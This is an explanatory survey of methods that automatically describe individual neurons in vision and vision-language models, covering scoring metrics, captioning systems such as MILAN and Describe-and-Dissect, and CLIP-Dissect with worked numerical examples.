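# Automated natural-language descriptions of neurons in vision models

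## What does it mean to describe a neuron in words?

An image model, such as a network that sorts photographs into classes, computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each picture. A neuron, or unit, is a part of the model that computes one of these numbers, and an image activates the neuron when that number is high. Some neurons follow patterns that people can name. For example, one may be activated by pictures of dogs, or by pictures with printed text, but not by most others. Automated description systems look for such patterns without a person inspecting the neuron, and describe the images that activate it in a word, phrase or sentence.

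Researchers automate neuron descriptions mainly because there are so many neurons. The last block of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048. But a wrong description can do harm. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its users trace a prediction to a neuron labeled "lung opacity", but the neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its scans. A doctor who relied on the label would trust the prediction for a false reason.

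### From an image to one number

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter yields a channel, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) and *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a method for testing descriptions, reduce the grid to a single number by averaging over its positions. Other researchers take the maximum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that image.

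The choice between average and maximum affects how strong a neuron's response appears. Suppose a channel has a 7 by 7 grid of positions. One image produces a value of 49 in a single position and zero elsewhere, and another produces a value of 1 everywhere. The averages are equal, but the maxima are 49 and 1. Averaging can therefore make a neuron that picks out small objects look weak. Both methods also discard the pattern's location in the image.

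Vision transformers need a different choice. As Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) describe in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, the model cuts the image into patches and encodes each patch as a vector, called a token. It adds one learned "class token", which it later uses to produce its output. Attention layers, which pass information between tokens, alternate with small networks (MLPs) that process each token separately. A neuron in an MLP therefore gives one number per token, so the researcher must decide which token to read or how to pool the numbers. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, avoid this decision by working on layers that already output a single vector per image.

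"Neuron" means somewhat different things in different papers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the term most broadly, counting as a unit anything in the network that gives one number per input. This includes weighted sums of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as many rarely active features.

### What a label claims

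A neuron assigns a number, its activation, to every possible image. Since nobody can check every image, researchers record the neuron's activations on a sample called the probing dataset, such as the validation images of ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). For n images, the activations form a list of n numbers called the neuron's activation vector.

Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a description should approximate, in terms a person can understand, the function from image to activation. By this standard, labeling a neuron "dog" claims both that images with dogs activate it and that images without dogs do not. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but has low activation on grass with no animals nearby. Someone who saw only the images that activate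 it most could label it "grass", which would fit all of those images but wrongly predict high activations for grass with no animals nearby.

To check a label, researchers compare the neuron's activations on the probing images with a concept vector, which lists the probability that each image contains the concept. These probabilities can come from the share of human raters who see the concept in the image, existing image labels, or a model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image. Many scoring methods work only with yes-or-no values, so researchers set the highest activations (the top 5%, for instance) to 1 and the rest to 0, and round the concept probabilities to 0 or 1, with one half as the cutoff.

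On this view, describing a neuron means searching for the concept whose vector best matches the neuron's. Yan and colleagues call this roughly the inverse of machine learning. Training starts with a concept, such as "cat", and searches for a function that matches it, whereas description starts with the function and searches for the concept. As in machine learning, a match on the sample may not hold beyond it.

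### Six animals and four labels

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show how a comparison can go wrong. The probing dataset has six images, and the neuron activates only on pets. In the table, a 1 marks an image that activates the neuron or fits the label.

| Image | Neuron | "dog" | "cat" | "pet" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
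| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| monkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| flamingo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three scores compare the neuron's column with a label's column. All three have the same numerator, the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, and they differ in what they divide it by:

- Recall divides by the number of images that activate the neuron.
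- Precision divides by the number of images that fit the label.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides by the number of images that do either.

| Score | "dog" | "cat" | "pet" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) |
| Precision | 2 of 2 (1) | 1 of 1 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 6 (0.5) |
| IoU | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 6 (0.5) |

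"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall. Recall is computed only over images that activate the neuron, so broadening a label can never lower it, and even "picture" would score 1. Precision, by contrast, is computed only over images that fit the label, so any narrower version of a correct label keeps a perfect score, and "dog" and "cat" both score 1. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU, because a label that is too narrow lowers the numerator and one that is too broad raises the denominator.

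The example also shows how much the choice of description depends on the probing dataset. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" and "pet" would fit exactly the same images, and no score could distinguish them on that dataset.

Some papers swap the names recall and precision. The definitions above treat the description as a prediction of the neuron. The paper by Yan and colleagues instead treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, so the two names trade places. Their analysis also shows that whichever score divides by the number of images showing the concept is imprecise when the concept is rare. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a probing dataset of 10,000 images contains about ten examples of it. By their formula, the score from ten examples can be off by as much as 0.43 at 95% confidence. Plain accuracy, the share of all 10,000 images on which neuron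 and label agree, has a margin of about 0.014. This smaller margin does not make accuracy the better choice for a rare concept, because a label that fits no image would agree with a rarely active neuron on almost every image.

### Correlation

Turning activations into zeros and ones throws away how strongly the neuron responds. Pearson correlation keeps this information. In words, it measures whether the activation rises above its own average on the same images where the concept's presence rises above its average. For activations a and concept values c over n images,

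ρ = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

where μ is the mean of a list and σ its standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1.

If we write the neuron's activations on the six animals as zeros and ones, the formula gives 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because that label fits every image, so the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. If we add a seventh image, a car that does not activate the neuron, "animal" scores 0.35 and "pet" still scores 1.

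Suppose instead that the two dogs produce an activation of 9, the cat 3 and the other three animals 0. Recall, precision and IoU do not change as long as the cat still counts as active, but the correlation of "pet" falls to 0.87 and that of "dog" rises to 0.96. Whether "dog" is now the better description is debatable. It predicts the activations more closely but leaves out the cat, and a single short label may be unable to convey both that the neuron responds to the cat and that it responds more strongly to the dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues systematically tested whether eighteen scores detect labels that are too broad or too narrow, and correlation was among the few that passed.

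### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

A description could instead cover how a neuron's activation affects the model's output, rather than how the image affects the activation. A common way to measure the effect on the output is ablation. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss on ImageNet changed.

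A description of what activates a neuron may not describe its effect on the model's output. The clearest example comes from language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Both facts are needed to see that the feature promotes the word "war" in expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". Across features from several language models, descriptions based on activating text better predicted what activates a feature, while descriptions based on the output better predicted its effect. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the sources generally worked best on both tests.

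Gandelsman and colleagues described CLIP neurons by their effect on the model's output and found that simple ablation can understate that effect. When they replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 of one CLIP model (ViT-B-32) with average values, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet images correctly. When they removed only what those neurons contribute through later attention layers, accuracy fell to 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the missing one. A small change after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does little.

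Nearly all the systems that describe neurons in image classifiers describe the inputs that activate a neuron rather than its effect on the output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that when one of these systems, Network Dissection, matches a unit to a concept, the match does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Oikarinen and colleagues largely accept this point. They consider input and output descriptions equally important but restrict their own framework to inputs, partly because input descriptions also cover units with no direct effect on the output.

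### From a fixed list to free language

The first automatic method drew its labels from a fixed list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel they kept the 0.5% of positions with the highest activations, computed the IoU between those regions and the labelled regions of every concept, and assigned the best-matching concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. They noted that a neuron matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person. Adding concepts took a lot of work, since each one needed new pixel labels. A fixed list also could not reveal concepts its makers had not thought of. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for splashes of water, which had no clear equivalent in the earlier concept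 lists. By 2022, models that connect images and text had become good enough to supply the words, and researchers began using them.

Three families of systems produce these descriptions. Captioning systems, such as MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues), write a phrase describing what is common to the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly. CLIP-matching systems, such as CLIP-Dissect, use CLIP to find the words that best fit the neuron's pattern of activations. In agents, such as MAIA, a language model that also accepts images chooses, generates and edits pictures to test its guesses about the neuron.

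The line between open-vocabulary methods and those with a predefined vocabulary is not sharp. CLIP-Dissect chooses labels from a list, by default 20,000 common English words, but the list can be extended without new labelled images. Kopf and colleagues classify it as open-vocabulary, while Zaigrajew and colleagues say it depends on a predefined vocabulary. In their own system, LINE, a language model proposes new labels, a text-to-image model generates pictures of them, and the system keeps the label whose pictures activate the neuron most.

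## How does a captioning system describe a neuron from its strongest images?

A phrase describing a neuron from its strongest images has to cover many images at once, and only the parts of them that activate the neuron. An ordinary image captioner cannot write such a phrase because it describes one image as a whole. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents MILAN, the first system to write free-form phrases for individual neurons.

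### Fifteen images with masks

In principle, a neuron's exemplar set contains every image region that activates it above some threshold. Nobody can list all of those, so MILAN keeps the 15 images that activate the neuron most. It sets the threshold at the neuron's 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of its activations exceed, and records the positions above it in each image as a mask. For the neuron that responds to grass near animals, the mask on a photograph of a cow in a field might cover the grass around the cow but not the sky.

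The rest of the method works from these 15 masked images alone. The neuron's weaker activations play no part in the description.

### Descriptions written by people

MILAN needs human descriptions of such sets of regions to imitate. Existing caption collections describe whole scenes, one image at a time, so Hernandez and colleagues built their own, called MILANNOTATIONS. It covers about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Six are the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet152 and the image generator BigGAN, each in one version trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. The seventh is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels.

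Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at the 15 images for a neuron and summarized in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. They were told that the regions might show one thing or several. Three people described each neuron, and each description took about 30 seconds.

The answers could differ a lot. For one neuron in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, the three people wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three phrases may fit the same 15 images, but they lead to different predictions about new ones. If the second phrase is right, a comb should activate the neuron, and if the third is right, a bicycle wheel should.

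### Two models of what people would write

Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on these sentences. One, a captioner, estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d to exemplar set E. It runs each of the 15 images through ResNet101, an ImageNet classifier, and takes its features at five depths, from the first convolutional layer to the last block. At each depth it multiplies the features by the mask and sums them over the image, which leaves one vector per image. A decoder then writes the description one word at a time, reweighting the 15 vectors for each word.

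The other model is a small language model that receives no images. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use description d regardless of the neuron.

This design limits MILAN to describing a neuron in terms of patterns that ResNet101's features can distinguish, using words the captioner learned from the annotators.

### Rewarding specific phrases

The captioner alone tends to favor safe phrases. "Grass" fits the grass neuron's images, but it also fits the images of many other neurons. MILAN therefore scores a description by how much more probable these particular images make it:

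score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

With λ = 1, this score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the description and the images. It is zero when the images don't change the description's probability, and it grows as they make the description more probable. Hernandez and colleagues found that full PMI tends to produce clumsy descriptions, because subtracting log p(d) penalizes common words such as "the". They therefore set λ to 0.2, which reduces the penalty to a fifth.

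To illustrate the effect, suppose the two models give these invented probabilities to three phrases for the grass neuron. The logarithms are natural.

| Phrase | Probability given the images | Probability for any neuron | Captioner alone (λ = 0) | Full PMI (λ = 1) | MILAN (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grass" | 0.06 | 0.03 | **−2.81** | 0.69 | −2.11 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.05 | 0.0005 | −3.00 | 4.61 | **−1.48** |
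| "grass animals" | 0.002 | 0.000001 | −6.21 | **7.60** | −3.45 |

The captioner alone selects "grass", the most probable phrase. Full PMI selects "grass animals", which scores well mainly because people would rarely write it about any neuron. With λ = 0.2, the specific and grammatical phrase scores highest.

λ sets how much probability the system will give up for a more specific phrase. "Grass" is 60 times as common as "grass near animals". With λ = 0.2, that difference counts as a factor of 60 to the power 0.2, or about 2.3, so the system chooses the longer phrase if the captioner gives it a probability above about 0.026. With λ = 1, any probability above 0.001 would be enough.

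MILAN cannot score every possible sentence, so it uses beam search. The captioner builds descriptions one word at a time and keeps the 50 most probable partial phrases at each step. MILAN then computes the weighted score for the final 50 and returns the highest-scoring one. The language model can therefore only reorder phrases that the captioner already rates highly.

Hernandez and colleagues compared this procedure with the captioner alone on four networks, each time leaving that network out of the training data. The weighted score brought the descriptions closer to the human ones on all four, by 0.01 to 0.08 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. The descriptions were still shorter and less varied than the annotators', averaging 2.7 words against 4.5 on neurons outside the training data and using about 1,000 different words against 4,600. Hernandez and colleagues call the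 descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

### Describe-and-Dissect: captions without training

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, argue that a captioner trained on a fairly small set of annotations becomes unreliable on neurons unlike those in the set. Their system, Describe-and-Dissect, connects three existing models without any training: BLIP, which captions images; GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model; and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Users can replace any of them when a better one appears.

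BLIP captions whole images and does not accept a mask, so Describe-and-Dissect crops out the regions the neuron responds to. For each strongly activating image, it computes the threshold that best separates high activations from low ones, draws boxes around the areas above the threshold, and crops the largest boxes that do not overlap too much. It adds these crops to the original probing dataset (Broden and the ImageNet validation images), then selects the images, whole or cropped, with the highest average activation.

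Bai and colleagues keep the whole images because crops alone can lead to misleading captions. For one neuron in layer 3 of ResNet-50, the crops were so small that BLIP tended to caption them misleadingly, and only the full images made it clear that the subject was dogs. Their other example is less convincing. For a neuron in layer 1, the crops suggested "blue" and the full images suggested "aquatic", which they consider richer. But a neuron that early in the network responds to only a small patch of the image at each position. It may well respond only to blue, in which case "aquatic" describes the photographs in the dataset rather than the neuron.

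BLIP then writes one caption per picture, and GPT-3.5 shortens each caption and looks for what they share. Bai and colleagues instruct it to produce a label of one to five words that covers most, but not necessarily all, of the captions, and they include two solved examples in the prompt. In one, the captions mention a girl in a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman, a red dress, a red Chevrolet and a red spool of cable, and the answer is "red-themed scenes". GPT-3.5 receives only the captions, so the method can fail if BLIP leaves out the shared feature, for example by writing "a toy car in a play room" without mentioning the red ottoman.

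The system generates five candidate labels in this way and chooses among them by experiment:

1. Stable Diffusion draws ten images for each candidate, 50 in all.
2. The network under study processes the 50 images, and the system ranks them by the neuron's activation.
3. For each candidate, the system takes the five best-ranked images, squares their ranks and averages the squares. A lower average is better.
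4. The candidates receive 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 points according to this average, and the system multiplies the points by how similar the generated images are to the neuron's original top images, as CLIP measures it.

Squaring the ranks penalizes inconsistency. A candidate whose five best images rank 6th to 10th has an average squared rank of 66, while one whose images rank 1st to 4th and 40th has an average of 326. The last step, which compares each candidate's images with the originals, can reverse the ranking based on the neuron's activations. If the leading candidate's images have a similarity of 0.55 to the originals and the runner-up's have 0.8, the runner-up wins with a score of 2.4 to 2.2. The choice of scoring rule matters little in practice, since Bai and colleagues found that three versions led to average human ratings within 0.04 of each other on a five-point scale.

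The selection step improves the descriptions modestly. On 200 neurons from four layers of ResNet-50, people rated the first candidate 3.84 on average and the description chosen by the full procedure 3.97. There was no difference in layer 1. Most of the quality therefore comes from the captions and the summary, and anyone short of computing time can skip the generated images.

Bai and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose the best of four descriptions for neurons in ResNet-50. The workers picked Describe-and-Dissect's description 51% of the time and MILAN's 13%. The comparison somewhat favors Describe-and-Dissect because the workers judged the descriptions against the ten images with the highest average activation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. The comparison also tests only whether a description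 fits a neuron's strongest images.

### GPT-4o as the captioner

A multimodal language model, which accepts images and text together, can replace both BLIP and GPT-3.5. It compares the images directly, so it can use details that a caption might omit. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o this way to describe neurons in LLaVA 1.5, which converts an image into tokens and passes them, along with text, to a language model. The neurons, 352,256 in total, are in the MLP layers of that language model.

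Xu and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations on the image and text tokens of 23,000 image-text pairs. To describe a neuron, they gave GPT-4o five of its 20 strongest examples, along with eight solved cases from other neurons, and asked for a one-sentence summary. For text, they listed each token with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. They could not do the same for images because GPT-4o divides a picture into tokens differently from LLaVA and cannot match a list of numbers to places in the image. They first tried translating image patches into codes from another network, but GPT-4o could not learn what the codes meant from a few examples. They then covered each image with a layer that is more transparent where the neuron's activation is higher, so the strongly activating patches show through and the rest fade.

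Altering the images can change the description. For one neuron, all five images showed rooms. GPT-4o described the neuron as "things related to indoor settings or rooms" from the unaltered images and as "things related to lamps" from the altered ones, and the neuron's activations did fall on the lamps. The strongest images usually share a setting as well as an object, and without the location of the activations, a captioner cannot tell which one the neuron responds to. MILAN's masks and Describe-and-Dissect's crops address the same problem. Xu and colleagues show only two such cases and do not measure how often the altered images help.

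Xu and colleagues tested the descriptions by simulation, which means predicting a neuron's activations from its description alone. An image segmentation model, Grounded SAM 2, marked the regions that fit the description in other images that strongly activated the neuron. The researchers then computed the correlation between the marked regions and the neuron's real activations on the image tokens. Across 800 neurons that respond mainly to images, the average correlation was 0.160 when the descriptions were written from strong examples and 0.140 when they were written from five random ones. The strongest images helped surprisingly little for these neurons, but much more for neurons that respond to text (0.240 against 0.149).

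The low figure partly reflects the limits of the segmentation model. The model marks each region only as fitting or not fitting the description, so it cannot reproduce the varying strength of a real activation. It may also fail to locate an abstract property, even when the description is correct.

### Heatmaps over the images

More recent systems place heatmaps on the images. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) described sparse-autoencoder features from the language model in LLaVA-MORE, another vision-language model. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to five of a feature's strongest examples, each an image with a question about it, and asked it to complete "this neuron activates for ..." in a short, specific sentence without hedging.

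A second prompt tests the description. GPT-4o-mini receives new examples, some that activate the feature strongly and some random ones, and marks which fit the description. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The description "this neuron activates for facing direction relations", written for a feature in layer 16, scored 0.8.

Naghashyar and colleagues ran this procedure with plain images and with heatmaps, and report that heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2. That would be a large gain, but there are reasons to treat it with caution:

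- They call the results early and give no breakdown by feature.
- The heatmaps do not show where the feature itself is active. They show where certain attention heads, parallel units inside an attention layer, draw information from the image. Naghashyar and colleagues chose the heads that contribute most to the feature, according to an estimate from the model's gradients.
- GPT-4o-mini receives the heatmaps during the test as well as when it writes the description. Some of the gain may come from an easier test rather than a better sentence.
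- The negative examples are random questions about images, so a description that is too broad could still score well. "Questions about position" might separate a facing-direction feature from random questions almost as successfully.

Later in 2026, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues extended the wider project to two more vision-language models, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5, in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. The paper uses the same description procedure and prompts as the earlier one and reports the same gain of 0.2. The two papers also share their lead researchers, so the two reports of this gain count as one finding. The later paper uses the descriptions as a qualitative check, not as a main result.

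The features in these models respond to text as well as to images. When Batra and colleagues replaced the image with plain gray and kept the question, the average activation of spatial features in PaliGemma 2 fell by only 8.3%, compared with 36.8% for features that respond to printed text in images. They had already excluded features that stopped responding when neutral prompts replaced the spatial questions, so words such as "left" cannot fully explain the small drop. Still, a description based only on the pictures would probably leave out much of what activates a spatial feature.

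### When the images share no single name

All of these systems are built on the assumption that the strongest images have something in common that a short phrase can name. The newer prompts make this assumption explicit. Xu and colleagues' prompt starts from the premise that "each neuron looks for some particular thing", and Naghashyar and colleagues require a single sentence. A language model that follows such instructions will probably name one topic even if the images don't share one. Describe-and-Dissect can return several labels for a neuron, but it returns one by default.

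MILAN can describe a neuron as responding to several things, because its annotators could list more than one. It described one neuron in ResNet18 as responding to both animals and vehicles. The neuron's connections to the output layer support this, since it strongly influences the classes "hermit crab" and "jeep". When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier predicted "amphibian", which in ImageNet means an amphibious vehicle. They took it for an animal class and considered the prediction a striking error, but it was close to correct and is weak evidence that the neuron makes the classifier confuse animals with vehicles.

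MILAN does not always list everything. For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the descriptions to test whether such mixed neurons matter to the classifier. They ranked ResNet18's neurons by how much the words in each description differed in meaning, then ablated them in that order, 2% at a time. ImageNet accuracy fell substantially less than when they ablated neurons at random, but it fell quickly when they began with neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions, such as words for colors or spatial relations. However, the ranking depends on MILAN's wording, so a mixed neuron would rank as ordinary if its description named only one of its topics.

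## How does CLIP assign a label to a neuron?

A CLIP-matching system labels a neuron by scoring each word in a predefined list against the neuron's activations and choosing the highest-scoring one, rather than composing a phrase as a captioning system does.

### Images and words in one space

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which converts its input into a vector called an embedding. Both kinds of embedding have the same number of dimensions, so a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each training update raised the similarity between each image in a batch and its own text, and lowered the image's similarity to the other texts in the batch.

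CLIP can sort photographs into classes it wasn't trained on. It embeds a photograph and a list of class names, then predicts the name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. To label a neuron, researchers apply the same idea to the set of photographs that activate it.

### From a matrix to a label

CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, needs three inputs: the network under study, a set of probing images and a concept set. The images need no labels, so a user can combine any pictures with any word list. The method then works in three steps:

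1. CLIP embeds every probing image and every concept. The similarities between them fill a table called the concept-activation matrix, with one row per image and one column per concept. Despite its name, the matrix contains nothing about the neuron.
2. The network under study processes the same images, which gives the neuron's activation vector.
3. A similarity function compares the activation vector with each column of the matrix. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

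Plain cosine similarity between the activation vector and a column performs poorly as the function in step 3, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead use soft weighted pointwise mutual information (softWPMI). It works like MILAN's score, including the penalty for concepts that fit almost anything, but takes the probabilities from the matrix instead of from two specially trained models.

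First, a softmax turns each row of the matrix into probabilities that add up to 1 across the concept set. It multiplies every similarity by 10, exponentiates it, and divides by the row's total. This gives p(t | x), the probability of concept t for image x. The method then has to decide which images count as the neuron's own. Any fixed number would be arbitrary, so each image gets a membership probability q. It falls in equal steps from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all others. The score is

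softWPMI(t) = Σᵢ log(1 − qᵢ + qᵢ · p(t | xᵢ)) − log p(t)

The sum is the logarithm of a product with one factor per image. The last term, p(t), is the average of this product over all neurons in the layer.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four images, three concepts and a layer of two neurons. All the numbers are invented. The first three columns of numbers are the concept-activation matrix, and the last two are the neurons' activations.

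| Image | "dog" | "sofa" | "picture" | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog on a beach | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 9 | 0 |
| dog on a sofa | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 6 | 2 |
| cat on a sofa | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1 | 5 |
| empty sofa | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0 | 7 |

For the dog on a beach, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.42, "sofa" 0.07 and "picture" 0.51. For the dog on a sofa, the probabilities are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38.

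With so few images, let only each neuron's top two count, with membership probabilities of 0.998 and 0.97. For neuron A and "dog", the first factor is 1 − 0.998 + 0.998 × 0.42, or about 0.42. The second is 1 − 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.31, or about 0.33. Their product is 0.139. The same calculation for every concept and both neurons gives:

| Concept | Product, neuron A | Product, neuron B | Average | Score, neuron A | Score, neuron B |
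|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.1391 | 0.0069 | 0.0730 | **0.64** | −2.36 |
| "sofa" | 0.0235 | 0.1834 | 0.1035 | −1.48 | **0.57** |
| "picture" | 0.2040 | 0.2699 | 0.2369 | −0.15 | 0.13 |

"Picture" has the largest product for both neurons, but it fits both about equally well, so the penalty cancels its lead. Neuron A gets the label "dog" and neuron B gets "sofa". Each label therefore depends on the other neurons in the layer. If every neuron in a layer responded to dogs, "dog" would score close to zero for all of them.

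With the default list of 20,000 words, the average probability of a concept is 1 in 20,000, so low that the small differences in membership have a large effect. Tripling a concept's probability from that average raises the factor for the top image by about 5%, but the factor for the 100th by only 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, the ten strongest images carry about a third of the total weight. Soft membership also limits how much one unsuitable image can lower a concept's score, since the factor for the 100th image cannot fall below 0.03.

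### Neurons with known answers

Each output neuron of a classifier has a correct label, the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50 to compare four similarity functions, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept set. The table shows how often each function chose the exact class name with three probing datasets. "Rank reorder" measures how closely the ranking of images by concept matches their ranking by neuron activation, and WPMI is the version of softWPMI in which each image counts either fully or not at all.

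| Similarity function | ImageNet validation images | Broden | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 57.5% | 36.3% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| softWPMI | 95.0% | 70.5% | 46.2% |

CLIP-Dissect did surprisingly well with images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, none of which is for dogs or birds. It gave the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons and the right species for 22 of the 59 bird neurons. It identified the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is possible because the score is relative, so "little blue heron" only has to be more probable for these pictures than for the pictures that activate other neurons. A label can therefore be chosen even if none of the neuron's images show the thing it names.

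A 95% success rate is weak evidence about hidden neurons, because training pushes each output neuron to respond to one class, the ImageNet images include photographs of that class, and the list of possible labels included its name. Oikarinen and Weng also used a sentence-embedding model to measure how close each label's meaning was to the class name. The average similarity was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with the list of 20,000 common words, 0.28 for MILAN and 0.30 for Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect's average fell to 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words.

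CLIP-Dissect tests its labels for hidden neurons indirectly, using the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. For each image, it finds the neuron that contributed most to the predicted class and guesses the class from that neuron's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Low accuracy is expected, because the top contributor often responds to something other than the class. CLIP-Dissect did best, although labels that happen to resemble class names also score higher on this test.

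CLIP-Dissect labeled five layers of ResNet-50, nearly 4,000 neurons, in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one GPU, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours on the same hardware. CLIP-Dissect requires no training, and it computes the concept-activation matrix once and reuses it for every neuron.

### Crops, masks and captions

CLIP embeds whole images, and CLIP-Dissect reduces each channel to one number, so the method cannot identify which part of an image the neuron responds to. In the first layer of ResNet-152, it labeled one neuron "underwater" and another "zebra", but Oikarinen and Weng think these neurons respond to blue and to stripes. For a third neuron, which responds to white backgrounds, the label did not mention the background.

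*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat et al., 2023) presents a system called FALCON. FALCON crops the images that strongly activate a neuron and uses CLIP to match the crops with captions from a large dataset of captioned images, such as LAION-400m. It then scores the words in those captions and keeps a few that the crops share. The candidate words come from the captions, so the user does not have to supply a list of them.

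FALCON also uses images that activate the neuron only weakly. If the captions of a neuron's strongest images mention both "dog" and "grass", but images of lawns without dogs barely activate it, FALCON can eliminate "grass". In softWPMI, images below the top 100 have no weight, so those lawn images could not lower the score of "grass".

SAND, by Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), masks the irrelevant parts of an image and then uses CLIP to find a concept for what remains. Unlike a rectangular crop, a mask can follow an irregular shape. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, a crop around the sofa would probably include the dog, but a mask could leave it out.

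Cropping or masking an image cannot separate two properties that occupy the same place. A zebra's stripes cover the zebra, so hiding the savanna behind it still leaves both "zebra" and "stripes" as possible labels. Telling them apart requires images with only one of the properties, such as photos of striped shirts.

### Labeling a transformer layer by layer

CLIP-Dissect is fast enough to label whole networks. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used it on four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The transformers had the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from labeled images, DINOv2 from unlabeled images, and MAE by filling in hidden parts of images. The fourth was the image encoder of a CLIP model. The probing dataset combined the ImageNet validation images with Broden, for a total of 113,305 images, and the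 concept set was the usual 20,000 words.

CLIP-Dissect always returns a label, even for a neuron that follows no clear pattern. Oikarinen and Weng suggested ignoring labels that score below 0.16, a cutoff they based on human ratings. But the scores depend on the probing images and the word list, so a cutoff chosen for one setup may not suit another. Dorszewski and colleagues instead used each layer's average score as the cutoff and discarded every label below it. This left about 310 to 330 labeled neurons per layer.

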